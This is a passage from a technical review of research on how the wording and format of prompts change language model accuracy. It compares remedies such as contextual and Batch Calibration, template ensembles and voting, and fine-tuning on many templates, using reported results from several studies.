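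Pecher and colleagues also scored the text that the models wrote. Under minimal prompts, the base LLaMA-3.1 model got 4% on SST2, mostly because it wrote something other than a label, and the standard deviation was under 4 points. Under instruction prompts, it got 73%, with a standard deviation of 21 points. The minimal prompts produced less variation because the model failed under all of them, so comparing variation alone would make them look better.

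Instructions may help by making the label words more probable. On AG News, the base LLaMA-3.1 model gave the label "world" an average probability of 0.00005 after a minimal prompt and 0.11 after an instruction prompt. When every label is as improbable as "world" was after the minimal prompt, small changes in wording can decide which label scores highest. Pecher and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the right answer from a model's internal vectors. In most cases, the probes did well on vectors from the middle layers even when the prompt was minimal, but their accuracy dropped in the last layers. This suggests that the model had often worked out the answer but failed to output it, which fits the finding of Hua and colleagues that better marking of answers removes much of the measured sensitivity.

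Some sensitivity remains with full instructions. When the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.2 model wrote out its answers on SST2, its scores still had a standard deviation of 19.5 points across instruction prompts. Adding the tags that separate the user's text from the model's reply cut this to 3.7 points.

Pecher and colleagues consider solved examples, two per label, the most consistent remedy. With minimal prompts on SST2, the examples raised the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1 model's score from 84.8% to 95.1% and cut its standard deviation from 4.0 points to 0.4. But adding examples lowered the base LLaMA-3.2 model's score from 82.6% to 56.6% and more than doubled its standard deviation. With instruction prompts on AG News, the examples had almost no effect, and the base LLaMA-3.1 model scored 62.85% both with and without them. The identical scores are odd, because eight extra examples would normally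 change at least a few answers.

### A rewriting recipe from 132,000 prompts

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for a more detailed rule. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, giving 132,000 prompts including the originals. The variants included paraphrases, changes of tone, typing errors, irrelevant background and deliberately vague wording. Qwen-plus answered every prompt, and Grok-4-fast marked the answers from 1 to 100, with accuracy and relevance counting for more than half of the mark. Vague wording can change a prompt's meaning, so not all of the variation in marks is prompt sensitivity in the sense used here.

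Instructions with higher average marks also had more stable marks. The fitted line was

$$\text{mean mark} = 93.60 - 1.083 \times \text{standard deviation},$$

and it accounted for 70% of the variation in the means. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law. Part of it follows from the scale, however, because marks stop at 100 and an instruction with an average near the top has little room to vary. One very bad answer among the eleven also lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation at the same time.

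To find out what stable prompts have in common, the team separated the 3,247 instructions with above-median marks and below-median variation from the rest, and counted which words and short phrases were unusually frequent in them. Two features stood out:

- Domain-specific terminology, such as "algorithm" or "protocol". "Validate function parameters" is more stable than "Check the inputs", which could refer to data types or to logic.
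- Explicit action directives, such as "compare and contrast" or "step-by-step explanation", which fix the shape of the answer.

A count like this cannot separate the effect of a word from the effect of the topic it appears with. For example, instructions that contain "algorithm" may be stable because the model is good at programming questions.

The team therefore built a program that adds both features to a prompt. It first replaces general words with technical ones, so that "fix the code" becomes a request to debug the implementation according to syntax standards. It then adds instructions about format or procedure, such as a request for bullet points. The team compared the original and rewritten prompts on 2,000 samples from each of six kinds of task. The table shows the marks from Grok and the scores on Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.

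| Task | Mean mark, before and after | Change in standard deviation of marks | Change in standard deviation of Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.2 → 83.2 | −40.4% | −40.7% |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 → 80.3 | −32.6% | −38.4% |
| Format conversion | 80.8 → 84.7 | −28.8% | −49.7% |
| Mathematics | 75.7 → 78.5 | −22.8% | −37.3% |
| Health | 83.5 → 81.5 | −50.2% | −50.1% |
| Creative writing | 78.9 → 72.6 | −53.1% | −46.9% |

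The paper's summary reports a 40.7% reduction in "performance variance" for code, but that figure is the fall in the standard deviation of Rouge-L. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it fell by about 65%. The spread of marks fell even more for creative writing and health, the only two tasks on which the average mark dropped. These two results go against the law above, under which steadier answers should also be better.

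Xie and colleagues say the two drops occur because the added constraints rule out some excellent answers along with the erratic ones, and they consider this trade-off worthwhile in health. Their programming example shows another drawback. The original prompt is a request for a Python function that sorts a list, and the rewritten one specifies QuickSort, a particular sorting algorithm. The answers are bound to vary less because the user is now asking for something narrower.

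The rewriting reduced variation on all six kinds of task, a broader result than any of the prompt searches achieved. But the program writes a new prompt for each request, so the rewriting method carries over to other tasks rather than any single prompt. The source of the 12,000 instructions also includes programming, mathematics and creative writing, so at least some of the six kinds of task were probably not new to the program.

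### Does the same rewording help everywhere?

*Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 120 tasks from 24 families, such as summarisation and sentiment analysis. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model rewrote each task's prompt in 26 ways, each making one type of linguistic change. The types fall into six groups, including morphology (the form of words, such as a different modal verb), lexicon (the choice of words) and syntax. Five open models, the best available in May 2024, then answered 200 examples per task under the original prompt and every rewording. The models are now old, but few studies cover as many tasks.

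Overall, rewording prompts had little effect, with a median gain of 1.16% and a median loss of 0.87%. The effects were larger within families of tasks. Title generation, text completion and question answering had the largest potential gains, between 5.6% and 6.0%, and small potential losses. Rewording could lower scores by almost 5% in commonsense classification, sentiment analysis and questions about word meanings. Changing the vocabulary raised scores by 10.8% in summarisation but could lower them in question rewriting.

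The same change could even have opposite effects on different models doing the same kind of task. In summarisation, morphological changes raised the score of Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, by 23.6%, but lowered the scores of LLaMA 3 8B by 16.4% and Gemma 7B by 16.1%.

Some of the successful rewordings also changed the prompt's content. In one of the study's examples, "Determine how people feel about this text" did worse than a version that asks whether the sentiment is positive, negative or neutral. The better prompt lists the permitted answers, so its advantage may be the same one that Pecher and colleagues found for instruction prompts.

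With the best wording for each task, LLaMA 3 8B would have gained 21.1%, enough to overtake the 70-billion-parameter version. Wahle and colleagues caution that finding the best prompt is difficult. The figure is also likely to be too high, because the best of 27 prompts was chosen after the scores were known. If each answer counts as right or wrong, a score near 58% on 200 examples has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so some prompts will have scored highest by chance.

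### When the best template depends on the question

All these methods look for one wording, or one way of writing, that is best for a whole task. They can therefore only remove the part of the sensitivity that is the same for every question. The rest, called the interaction share, depends on the question. It averaged 54% in Sadrieh's experiments but varied widely between datasets.

| Dataset | What the model has to do | Templates | Interaction share, average of four models |
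|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 9 | 76% |
| ANLI (three parts) | Decide whether one statement follows from another | 15 | 75% |
| RTE | Decide whether one statement follows from another | 9 | 63% |
| StoryCloze | Choose the ending of a story | 5 | 55% |
| COPA | Choose a cause or an effect | 7 | 54% |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 10 | 42% |
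| CB | Decide whether one statement follows from another | 15 | 34% |
| WinoGrande | Work out what an ambiguous word or gap refers to | 6 | 33% |
| HellaSwag | Choose the continuation of a text | 5 | 15% |

Suppose the gap between the best and worst template on a single question averages 40 points (an invented figure) on both ANLI and HellaSwag. With an interaction share of 75%, the best template for the whole of ANLI would beat the worst by only 10 points. With a share of 15%, the difference on HellaSwag would be 34 points, so choosing a good template there would solve most of the problem. Sadrieh found that a few HellaSwag templates do badly on all questions, and a user could drop those.

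A user cannot tell which case applies from the kind of task. ANLI, RTE and CB all involve judging whether one statement follows from another, yet their shares range from 34% to 75%. Someone who solved the problem on CB by finding a good template could not expect the same approach to work as well on ANLI.

The share is based on the best and worst of a limited set of templates, so adding templates can change it. A large set does not guarantee a high share, since CB's was low with 15 templates. A search might also find a better wording than any of the 5 to 15 in the set. The share fell from 57% in the smaller Llama model to 53% in the larger one, and from 66% to 41% in the Qwen models. Sadrieh advises caution about the larger Qwen model, whose output layer the training left unchanged.

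Choosing a different template for each question could in principle avoid the obstacle, but it requires knowing which template will produce the right answer before knowing the answer.

The ranking of templates also changes from model to model, as Sclar and colleagues had found for formats. Sadrieh picked the best and worst template in each dataset for each of the two small models, in order to train on a single template per dataset. The two models had the same best template on only about 30% of datasets and the same worst template on about 43%. With an average of 6.3 templates per dataset, chance alone would produce agreement on at least 16%. The worst template may therefore carry over between models somewhat more often than the best, but the difference is only about six of the 48 training datasets.

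## Do calibration and averaging work on every kind of task?

A well-chosen prompt often loses its advantage on another task or model, and on many datasets no single template suits every question. Calibration and averaging don't depend on finding a good template. Calibration keeps the prompt and corrects the model's answer probabilities for a bias that the prompt causes. Averaging runs several templates on the same question and combines the answers. Neither method changes the model's weights, and their basic forms need no examples with known answers, so they look easy to apply to a new task.

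(In statistics, calibration usually means that forecasts made with 70% confidence come true 70% of the time. The methods below have a different aim.)

### Contextual calibration

The idea comes from Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, who studied GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. With four solved film reviews in the prompt, merely reordering the reviews could move the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54% to 93%. Zhao and colleagues traced this instability to three biases:

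- The model favours answers that occur often among the solved examples.
- It favours answers near the end of the prompt. When three positive reviews came first and a negative one last, it called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative.
- It favours words that were common in its training text. In a test with 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Together, these biases typically shift all the probabilities in one direction. Under one sentiment prompt, the model gave many bad reviews a probability of more than 50% of being positive, so it misclassified them. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 68% would have classified 94% of the reviews correctly, because the model still gave most good reviews a higher probability than the bad ones.

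Contextual calibration estimates the right cut-off without any labelled data:

1. Take the full prompt, with its solved examples, and put "N/A" where the question should go.
2. Record the probability of each answer. In the paper's example, the model gave "Positive" 61.8%, although an input with no content should get 50%.
3. For each real question, divide the probability of each answer by its probability for "N/A", and choose the answer with the largest result.

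If $C$ stands for the template and its solved examples, and $x$ for the question, the chosen answer is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{p(y \mid x, C)}{p(y \mid \text{N/A}, C)} .$$

Suppose the model gives a review 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative". Dividing these by 0.618 and 0.382 gives 0.94 and 1.10, so the answer changes to "Negative". A review now needs more than 61.8% for "Positive" to be classified as positive.

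The correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news into four topics from 43.9% to 73.9% when the prompt had no solved examples. Across 15 prompt formats for the film reviews, it raised both the average and the worst accuracy, and accuracy varied less between formats. But on RTE, which asks whether one statement follows from another, the largest GPT-3 scored 57.8% with or without the correction when given no solved examples. With eight, the correction lowered its accuracy by 0.7 points.

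The correction is also slightly sensitive to the choice of meaningless input. On the film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the input was "the", and 79.4% when it was "the man." Zhao and colleagues got 79.0% by averaging over three inputs, one of them an empty string.

### When a meaningless input has a meaning

Unlike film reviews, each RTE question contains two texts. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Batch Calibration* that this can make contextual calibration harmful. They tested PaLM 2, a family of Google models, on 13 classification tasks, most of which involve comparing texts.

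One of these tasks is QNLI, in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. With "N/A" in both slots, the question and the sentence are identical. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model takes this match as evidence that the sentence answers the question, and so leans towards "yes". The correction then treats this lean as a bias and pushes the answers to real questions towards "no". It lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, the smaller model in the main results, from 81.2% to 56.9%. Replacing "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts also lowered accuracy, to 65.6%.

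Across all 13 tasks, contextual calibration lowered the smaller model's average from 66.2% to 62.4% and raised the larger model's from 75.2% to 77.8%. The method needs no retraining, but it may not work on pairs of texts even if it works on single texts.

### Batch Calibration

Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced the artificial input with real questions. Their method, Batch Calibration, runs the model on a batch of $B$ unlabelled questions $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(B)}$ and computes each answer's average score. In the form that Seleznyov and colleagues used in their later comparison, the scores are log probabilities, and the corrected answer is

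$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left[ \log p(y \mid x, C) - \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \log p(y \mid x^{(i)}, C) \right].$$

If a prompt makes the model lean towards "yes", the average score for "yes" over the batch is high, so the formula subtracts more from each "yes" score. About 10 unlabelled questions were enough for good results, and a running average can update the correction as new questions arrive. The correction needs almost no extra computing because the model has to answer these questions anyway.

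Batch Calibration raised the average accuracy on the 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4% for the smaller PaLM 2 model and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger one. On QNLI, the two models scored 82.5% and 87.9%. On RTE, the method improved on uncorrected prompting across ten templates, and it recovered much of the accuracy lost when the answer labels were pairs of emoji. Some templates still worked better than others after the correction.

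Despite gains on other tasks, the larger model lost about 3 points on QQP and MRPC, which both test whether two texts mean the same thing.

### When most answers really are "yes"

The formula relies on the right answers being roughly balanced. If half the right answers in a batch are "yes" and the model's average for "yes" is 0.85, the prompt has probably introduced a bias. But if 85% of the right answers are "yes", an unbiased model should produce the same average. Batch Calibration corrects the average in both cases because it cannot distinguish them without labels.

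If nearly all the right answers in a batch are "yes", the two averages might correspond to probabilities of about 0.85 and 0.15. The model might then give "yes" a probability of 0.80 on the next question.

| | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for this question | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Average over the batch | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Difference of the logarithms | −0.06 | +0.29 |

"No" now has the higher score, so the answer flips, although the model was fairly confident and probably right. Any question scoring below 0.85 would flip too.

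Contextual calibration does not have this problem, because its correction depends only on the prompt, not on the mix of questions. The two methods can therefore fail on different tasks, since an "N/A" input is risky when the model has to compare two texts and a batch average is risky when one answer is much more common than the others.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a version with an adjustable strength $\gamma$, which multiplies the batch average before the subtraction. A strength of 0 leaves the model uncorrected, and a strength of 1 gives ordinary Batch Calibration. They tried a range of values and kept the one with the best accuracy on labelled examples. This raised the smaller model's average accuracy only from 74.3% to 75.3%, but the effect varied by task. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 83.9% on CB and from 68.6% to 74.3% on MRPC, and fell by 1 to 2 points on RTE and all three parts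 of ANLI. The adjustment can protect against overcorrection, but it requires labelled examples for each new task, which calibration was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Which kind of sensitivity calibration can remove

When there are two possible answers, both forms of calibration only move the cut-off between them, but this can still remove some sensitivity that choosing a better template cannot. Suppose template A makes the model lean towards "yes" and template B makes it lean towards "no". The model then wrongly answers "yes" to some questions with template A, and wrongly answers "no" to others with template B. On a balanced test, both templates may have the same accuracy, which makes the interaction share 1. Moving each template's cut-off to the right place could correct both sets of mistakes.

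Calibration can't help if a rewording makes "yes" more probable on one question and less probable on another for reasons unrelated to the correct answers. It applies the same new cut-off to every question, so it doesn't change how the questions rank by their probability of "yes". If the model gives "yes" a higher probability on a question whose answer is "no" than on one whose answer is "yes", no cut-off gets both right.

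### Template ensembles

A template ensemble puts each question to the model under several templates and combines the results, so there is no need to pick a single template. Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin proposed it in *Mind Your Format* (2024) after testing 21 models of 770 million to 70 billion parameters on four classification datasets. They found that a poor template could reduce even the strongest models to guessing, and that the best templates for one model did not carry over to others in the same family.

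With templates $f_1, \dots, f_N$, averaging chooses

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, f_i).$$

The alternative is a majority vote, in which each template contributes only its top answer. The two rules can disagree.

| | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Template 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Template 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |
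| Combined | 0.42 | 0.58 | Yes, by 2 to 1 |

Averaging gives "no" because template 3 produced an extreme probability. If that template led the model to perform the wrong task, voting is the safer rule. But if template 3 is the only one that states the task clearly, averaging is better because it gives that template's result more weight.

An ensemble can be more accurate than any of its templates. Suppose each of three templates leads to a wrong answer on a different one of three questions. Every template has an accuracy of two thirds, so choosing between them doesn't improve accuracy. But two templates are right on each question, so a majority vote gets all three right. A vote can also be less accurate than every template. If each template is right on only one question, a different one each time, and there are two possible answers, the vote is wrong on all three. Voting makes the answers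 more stable in both cases, but it makes them more accurate only if most templates lead to the right answer.

Averaging over five templates takes five runs of the model per question. Someone who picks five other templates may also get different answers.

### Sensitivity-aware decoding

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, proposed penalising unstable answers. They measured sensitivity by altering parts of the question and counting how often the model's prediction differed from its most common one. Across their models and prompts, higher accuracy went with lower sensitivity (correlation −0.88).

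Sensitivity-aware decoding uses such an estimate while the model is choosing its answer. In simplified form, it picks

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left[ \alpha\, p(y \mid x) - (1 - \alpha)\, s_y \right],$$

where $s_y$ is the instability of candidate $y$ across the altered versions and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. An answer with a slightly lower probability can win if it is more stable. The penalty has to differ between candidates, because subtracting the same number from all of them would not change the choice.

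Lu and colleagues found the method most helpful when the prompt contained little information. It is less directly suited to prompt sensitivity because the altered versions change the question itself, and changing an important word may change the correct answer.

### Comparing the methods under the same conditions

These methods come from separate papers with different models and tasks, so their published gains can't be compared directly. Seleznyov and colleagues tested them all on the 52 tasks and eight open models they had used to compare scoring rules. They presented each task in ten formats, with up to 1,000 examples.

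The baseline was ordinary few-shot prompting with two solved examples. The ensembles averaged probabilities over five formats. The sensitivity-aware method replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones, a cruder change than the one Lu and colleagues used. The team also trained the models with LoRA on separate examples of the same 52 tasks, written in varied formats.

For each model, they calculated how much a method changed the spread on each task, then used a t-test to check whether the average change differed from zero.

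| Method | Models with a significantly lower spread | Accuracy compared with the few-shot baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Batch Calibration | 6 of 8 | Higher on all 8 models |
| Template ensembles (averaging) | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| LoRA on varied formats | 1 of 8 | Much higher |

Batch Calibration was the most stable method and needed almost no extra computation. The team found that the ensembles were less accurate because one format sometimes did badly and skewed the averaged probabilities, as template 3 could in the example above.

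The LoRA result is more surprising because the models trained on the tested tasks, with labelled answers and varied formats, yet evidently did not become much less sensitive to format. Their accuracy rose well above that of the other methods, but the spread fell on only one of the eight models, rose on another and did not change significantly on the other six. Adding a consistency loss, which penalises different outputs for equivalent prompts, led to lower accuracy and a higher spread than LoRA alone.

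### A different mix of answers

The comparison also included the situation in which Batch Calibration should fail. Seleznyov and colleagues removed examples from each task until 90% of those left belonged to the most frequent class. Accuracy is misleading on such data, since a model that always gives the common answer scores 90%. They therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient. For two classes, it is

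$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ count the right answers in each class and $FP$ and $FN$ the wrong ones. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always gives the same answer makes the numerator zero, and by convention scores 0.

They then ranked the methods by this coefficient, with 1 as the best possible rank, and averaged the ranks over models and tasks.

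| Method | Average rank, original data | Average rank, 90% in one class |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on varied formats | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Batch Calibration | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Few-shot baseline | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Template ensembles | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Batch Calibration did better than the few-shot baseline before the data was skewed, and worse afterwards. All the methods did worse on the skewed data, but Batch Calibration's performance fell the most, as expected from the formula. The test doesn't show whether Batch Calibration still reduced the spread across formats, because the ranks give only the order of the methods and the coefficient measures whether answers are right. Batch Calibration could have made the same wrong correction under every format.

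A 90% majority is extreme for a benchmark but not for ordinary use. Nearly all the messages that an abuse filter checks, for example, may be not abusive. On the scale from the start of the report, Batch Calibration works with new examples and new formats, but a different mix of answers can be enough to make it harmful. A user who knows the usual mix could allow for it, but that takes labelled data or a reliable estimate from elsewhere.

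### New format combinations and new tasks

Seleznyov and colleagues tested LoRA on two further changes. In one, the test formats combined familiar components in new ways. For example, a model might have trained on capital letters and on dashes, but never on both together. The new combinations hardly affected accuracy or sensitivity, but this is weak evidence of generalisation because the training had done little to reduce sensitivity in the first place.

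The other change was to the training data. The team trained the models on about 50,000 short-answer examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a general collection of synthetic tasks, again with varied formats. Accuracy on the same 52 tasks as before fell below that of the few-shot baseline, which involves no training.

LoRA's large accuracy gain therefore depended on training on the test tasks. Seleznyov and colleagues say that other data or training settings might have worked better. They used the same settings for every LoRA run, with one pass through the data, so the result is stronger evidence against this recipe than against training on varied formats in general.

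### Voting on larger models

Many commercial services don't reveal answer probabilities, which rules out Batch Calibration and averaging. Seleznyov and colleagues instead used a majority vote across formats for the 2025 models GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. They tested only 10 of the 52 tasks to save money.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Standard deviation across formats | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, few-shot | 0.563 | 0.052 | 0.161 |
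| Qwen 2.5 7B, few-shot | 0.605 | 0.058 | 0.190 |
| GPT-4.1, few-shot | 0.624 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| GPT-4.1, voting | 0.625 | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| DeepSeek V3, few-shot | 0.741 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| DeepSeek V3, voting | 0.742 | 0.009 | 0.028 |

The larger models were much less sensitive to begin with, although the spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Voting cut the average spread by 44% for GPT-4.1 and 38% for DeepSeek V3. It reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and accuracy hardly changed.

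Simple averaging would produce a reduction of about this size. The mean of five independent measurements has a standard deviation 55% lower than a single measurement, and here the standard deviation fell by 50% and 40%. Voting seems to have evened out the differences between formats without making the model better at the task, which is still useful for getting a stable score.

Seleznyov and colleagues say voting did not reduce accuracy because one bad format affects a vote less than an average. This is plausible, but the averaging results come from small open models and the voting results from large ones, which may have done badly on fewer formats. A direct comparison would apply both methods to the same models. Stronger models have also appeared since, and the gains may be smaller for models that are less sensitive to the prompt.

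### Reasoning step by step and adding examples

A user can also ask the model to reason before it answers, which needs neither probabilities nor several templates. *Brittlebench* tested this in the side experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned earlier, in which the altered questions had typos, missing small words or extra spaces.

| | Accuracy on original questions | Accuracy on altered questions | Loss |
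|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

Reasoning reduced the loss by 0.41 points, a statistically significant but small difference. It made the model more accurate on both the original and the altered questions, but the alterations still increased errors by almost the same proportion. The error rate rose from 8.0% to 10.8% without reasoning, an increase of 35%, and from 7.0% to 9.4% with reasoning, an increase of 34%.

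*Brittlebench* suggests that reasoning protects an answer from altered wording only if the wording doesn't make the reasoning itself worse. GPT-5 rated the quality of Claude's reasoning from 0 to 100, and the ratings fell by about 2 points on altered questions. Better-rated reasoning also led to right answers more often. But GPT-5 could see the correct answer, so it may have marked reasoning down for reaching a different one, even though it was told to ignore whether the answer was right.

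Results were less favourable on older models. Lu and colleagues compared step-by-step prompts with ordinary instructions on three models, including a version of GPT-3.5. The step-by-step prompts raised average accuracy from 71.1% to 72.9%, but they also raised average sensitivity from 0.226 to 0.270, on a scale where 0 means that altering the question never changes the answer. These alterations could change what a question meant, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. Neither study gives much support for relying on reasoning as a fix.

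*Brittlebench* also tested adding solved examples to the prompt. On average, the examples lowered accuracy on the original questions for five of the six open-weight models, although the paper describes them as raising it. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43.5% to 33.1%. The paper also says that examples make models more sensitive, and they did make some models more vulnerable to paraphrases. Qwen3 8B lost up to 0.6 points to paraphrasing without examples and up to 3.2 points with them. Pecher and colleagues had found that solved examples were the most consistent remedy on simpler classification tasks, so this fix does not transfer reliably either.

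### What each method needs, and what works on free-form text

| Method | Needs answer probabilities | Kind of answer it can handle | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Yes | A fixed list, or a short text that its first token largely determines | One per question, plus a few per prompt |
| Batch Calibration | Yes | A fixed list, with a roughly even mix of right answers | One per question |
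| Template ensemble, averaging | Yes | A fixed list | One per template |
| Template ensemble, voting | No | Answers that a program can match with one another | One per template |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | Yes | Tested mainly on fixed lists | Several per question |
| Step-by-step reasoning | No | Any | One longer run per question |

LoRA instead requires training data and either the model's weights or a fine-tuning service. Such services usually give the user little control over how the training works.

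Zhao and colleagues tried calibration on written answers. For tasks such as finding an airline's name in a sentence, they corrected only the probabilities of the first token, because that token largely determined the rest of the answer. With one solved example, this raised the smallest GPT-3 model's score for finding departure dates from 42.3% to 65.6%. The score of a model with 13 billion parameters fell from 97.9% to 95.5%. Correcting only the first token makes sense for a date or a name. But a summary might start with "The" whatever it says, so correcting that word's probability would do little for the content. Zhao and colleagues left open-ended text to future work, as did Zhou and colleagues two years later, and the comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues does not cover it.

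Voting can also be used on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because each written solution ends in a number that a program can extract and count. In the *Brittlebench* results, padding the prompt cut Qwen3 32B's average score on these problems from 65.1% to 20.5%, while Llama 3.3 70B lost only 4.5 points. No one in these studies tested whether voting across templates would recover the loss, and it would fail wherever most of the templates led to the wrong number.

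Votes are hard to count when the outputs are longer texts. Lu and colleagues point out that two texts can have the same meaning but differ greatly in length and wording. Two correct programs can also differ in almost every line. A second model could judge which texts agree, but its mistakes would affect the result, and summaries that agree on the main points may still differ in details that matter to the reader. The remaining options for a summary or a letter are step-by-step reasoning, which had a small measured benefit on multiple-choice questions, and changing the prompt or the model itself.

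## Does training on many wordings carry over to unseen tasks?

During training, a model can also learn to cope with different wordings. In ordinary instruction tuning, each dataset comes with one template, so a model might see every film review followed by "Is this review positive or negative?" It learns the task but may also come to depend on that phrase. In multi-template training, the model sees the same examples under several templates, each time with the right answer.

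Let $x_{j,l}$ be example $j$ written out with template $l$, and $y_{j,l}$ the answer that the template expects. For $m$ examples and $k$ templates, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{l=1}^{k} \log p_\theta(y_{j,l} \mid x_{j,l}).$$

Single-template training is the case $k = 1$. The formula rewards correct answers under each template separately and has no term for agreement between templates, so any consistency is a by-product of the model answering correctly more often.

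Training on many wordings requires extra computation only once, whereas a template ensemble requires it for every question. But the model might learn only that particular phrasings of a sentiment question are equivalent, which wouldn't help with a question about pronouns. The training would carry over to unseen tasks only if the model learned to work out what any prompt asks for.

### PAFT: new prompts for a familiar task

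Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, tested the idea with a large number of prompts per task. The name stands for prompt-agnostic fine-tuning, and the method works like this:

1. Ten language models write prompts for one task. They write some after seeing good prompts by humans and others without any examples, so the collection includes weaker prompts as well.
2. The team splits the prompts at random into 400 for training and 50 for testing.
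3. Training starts with a randomly chosen prompt and keeps it for $K$ steps (four by default), each with new examples. It then picks another prompt at random, and continues like this for three passes through the data.

The team applied this to LLaMA3-8B with LoRA, on two tests of everyday reasoning (HellaSwag and PIQA), one test of resolving ambiguous references (WinoGrande) and both parts of a reading test (RACE). For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model with a single prompt, chosen in various ways. The table gives averages over the five test sets.

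| Prompts used in fine-tuning | Mean accuracy on the 50 test prompts | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 61.2% | 8.4 |
| One, written by a person | 81.9% | 4.8 |
| The one with the highest accuracy on the training data | 80.3% | 3.6 |
| One chosen by ZOPO, a prompt search method | 83.3% | 3.6 |
| 400, with $K = 4$ | 87.5% | 1.3 |

Training on many prompts gave the highest accuracy and the least variation, and took no longer than training on one. (The paper's headline results mix different values of $K$, but their mean accuracy is almost the same, at 87.6%.) Most of the benefit came from the first ten or so prompts.

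These tests used new prompts, but each model answered questions from the task it had trained on, so the result reaches the second step of the scale at the start of the report. The test prompts were also similar to the training prompts, because the same ten models wrote both. Among the ten prompts the paper prints from each set, one HellaSwag test prompt and one PIQA test prompt also appear in the training lists, although the paper describes the two sets as entirely distinct.

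Part of the gain probably comes from giving answers in a format the scoring program can read. WinoGrande offers two options, so guessing should score about 50%, but the model without fine-tuning averaged 45%, probably because the program couldn't read some of its answers. The models trained on 400 prompts also finished the tests in about a quarter of the time the single-prompt models took, which Wei and colleagues attribute to shorter answers. If the single-prompt models wrote at length whenever a prompt was unfamiliar, some of their errors may also have been answers the program couldn't read.

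This may also explain why the results look much better than those of Seleznyov and colleagues, who found that LoRA on varied formats lowered the spread on only one of eight models. Their baseline was an untrained model with two solved examples in the prompt. The examples already show what an answer should look like, so training has less to fix.

### Training on 48 datasets and testing on 11 others

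*Prompt-Robust Language Models*, which Sadrieh wrote with Michal Štefánik, tests the harder case. As in Sadrieh's thesis, the models are trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others from unseen kinds of task. PAFT's models were trained on two of those 11, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

People wrote all the templates, which come from PromptSource, a public library. Each training dataset has 4 to 12 templates and contributes at most 10,240 examples. The authors fully fine-tuned Llama3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, and used LoRA on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. All four were base models, so no earlier instruction tuning could affect the comparison. The main score is Rouge-L, which measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1.

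Training changes the weights after each batch of examples, 256 in this case. The authors compared four ways of filling the batches:

- **Single template:** each dataset has one template throughout.
- **Full shuffling:** examples and templates mix at random.
- **All templates together:** a batch contains fewer examples, but each appears under every template of its dataset.
- **One template per batch:** every example in a batch has the same template, and later batches repeat the examples under the others. PAFT's schedule is similar.

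In the table, the first number is the average score over all templates. The second is the score with each dataset's worst template, averaged over the 11 test datasets.

| Training | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.639 / 0.519 | 0.634 / 0.416 |
| Single template, five passes | 0.494 / 0.242 | 0.519 / 0.354 | not run | not run |
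| Full shuffling | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.642 / 0.458 | 0.668 / 0.485 |
| All templates together | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.648 / 0.464 | 0.655 / 0.467 |
| One template per batch | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.645 / 0.493 | 0.653 / 0.462 |

Training the two small models on several templates raised the average by 4 to 6 points and the worst-template score by 10 to 17. The extra training steps that come with showing each example under several templates don't explain most of the gain, because five passes with a single template take about as many steps and helped much less.

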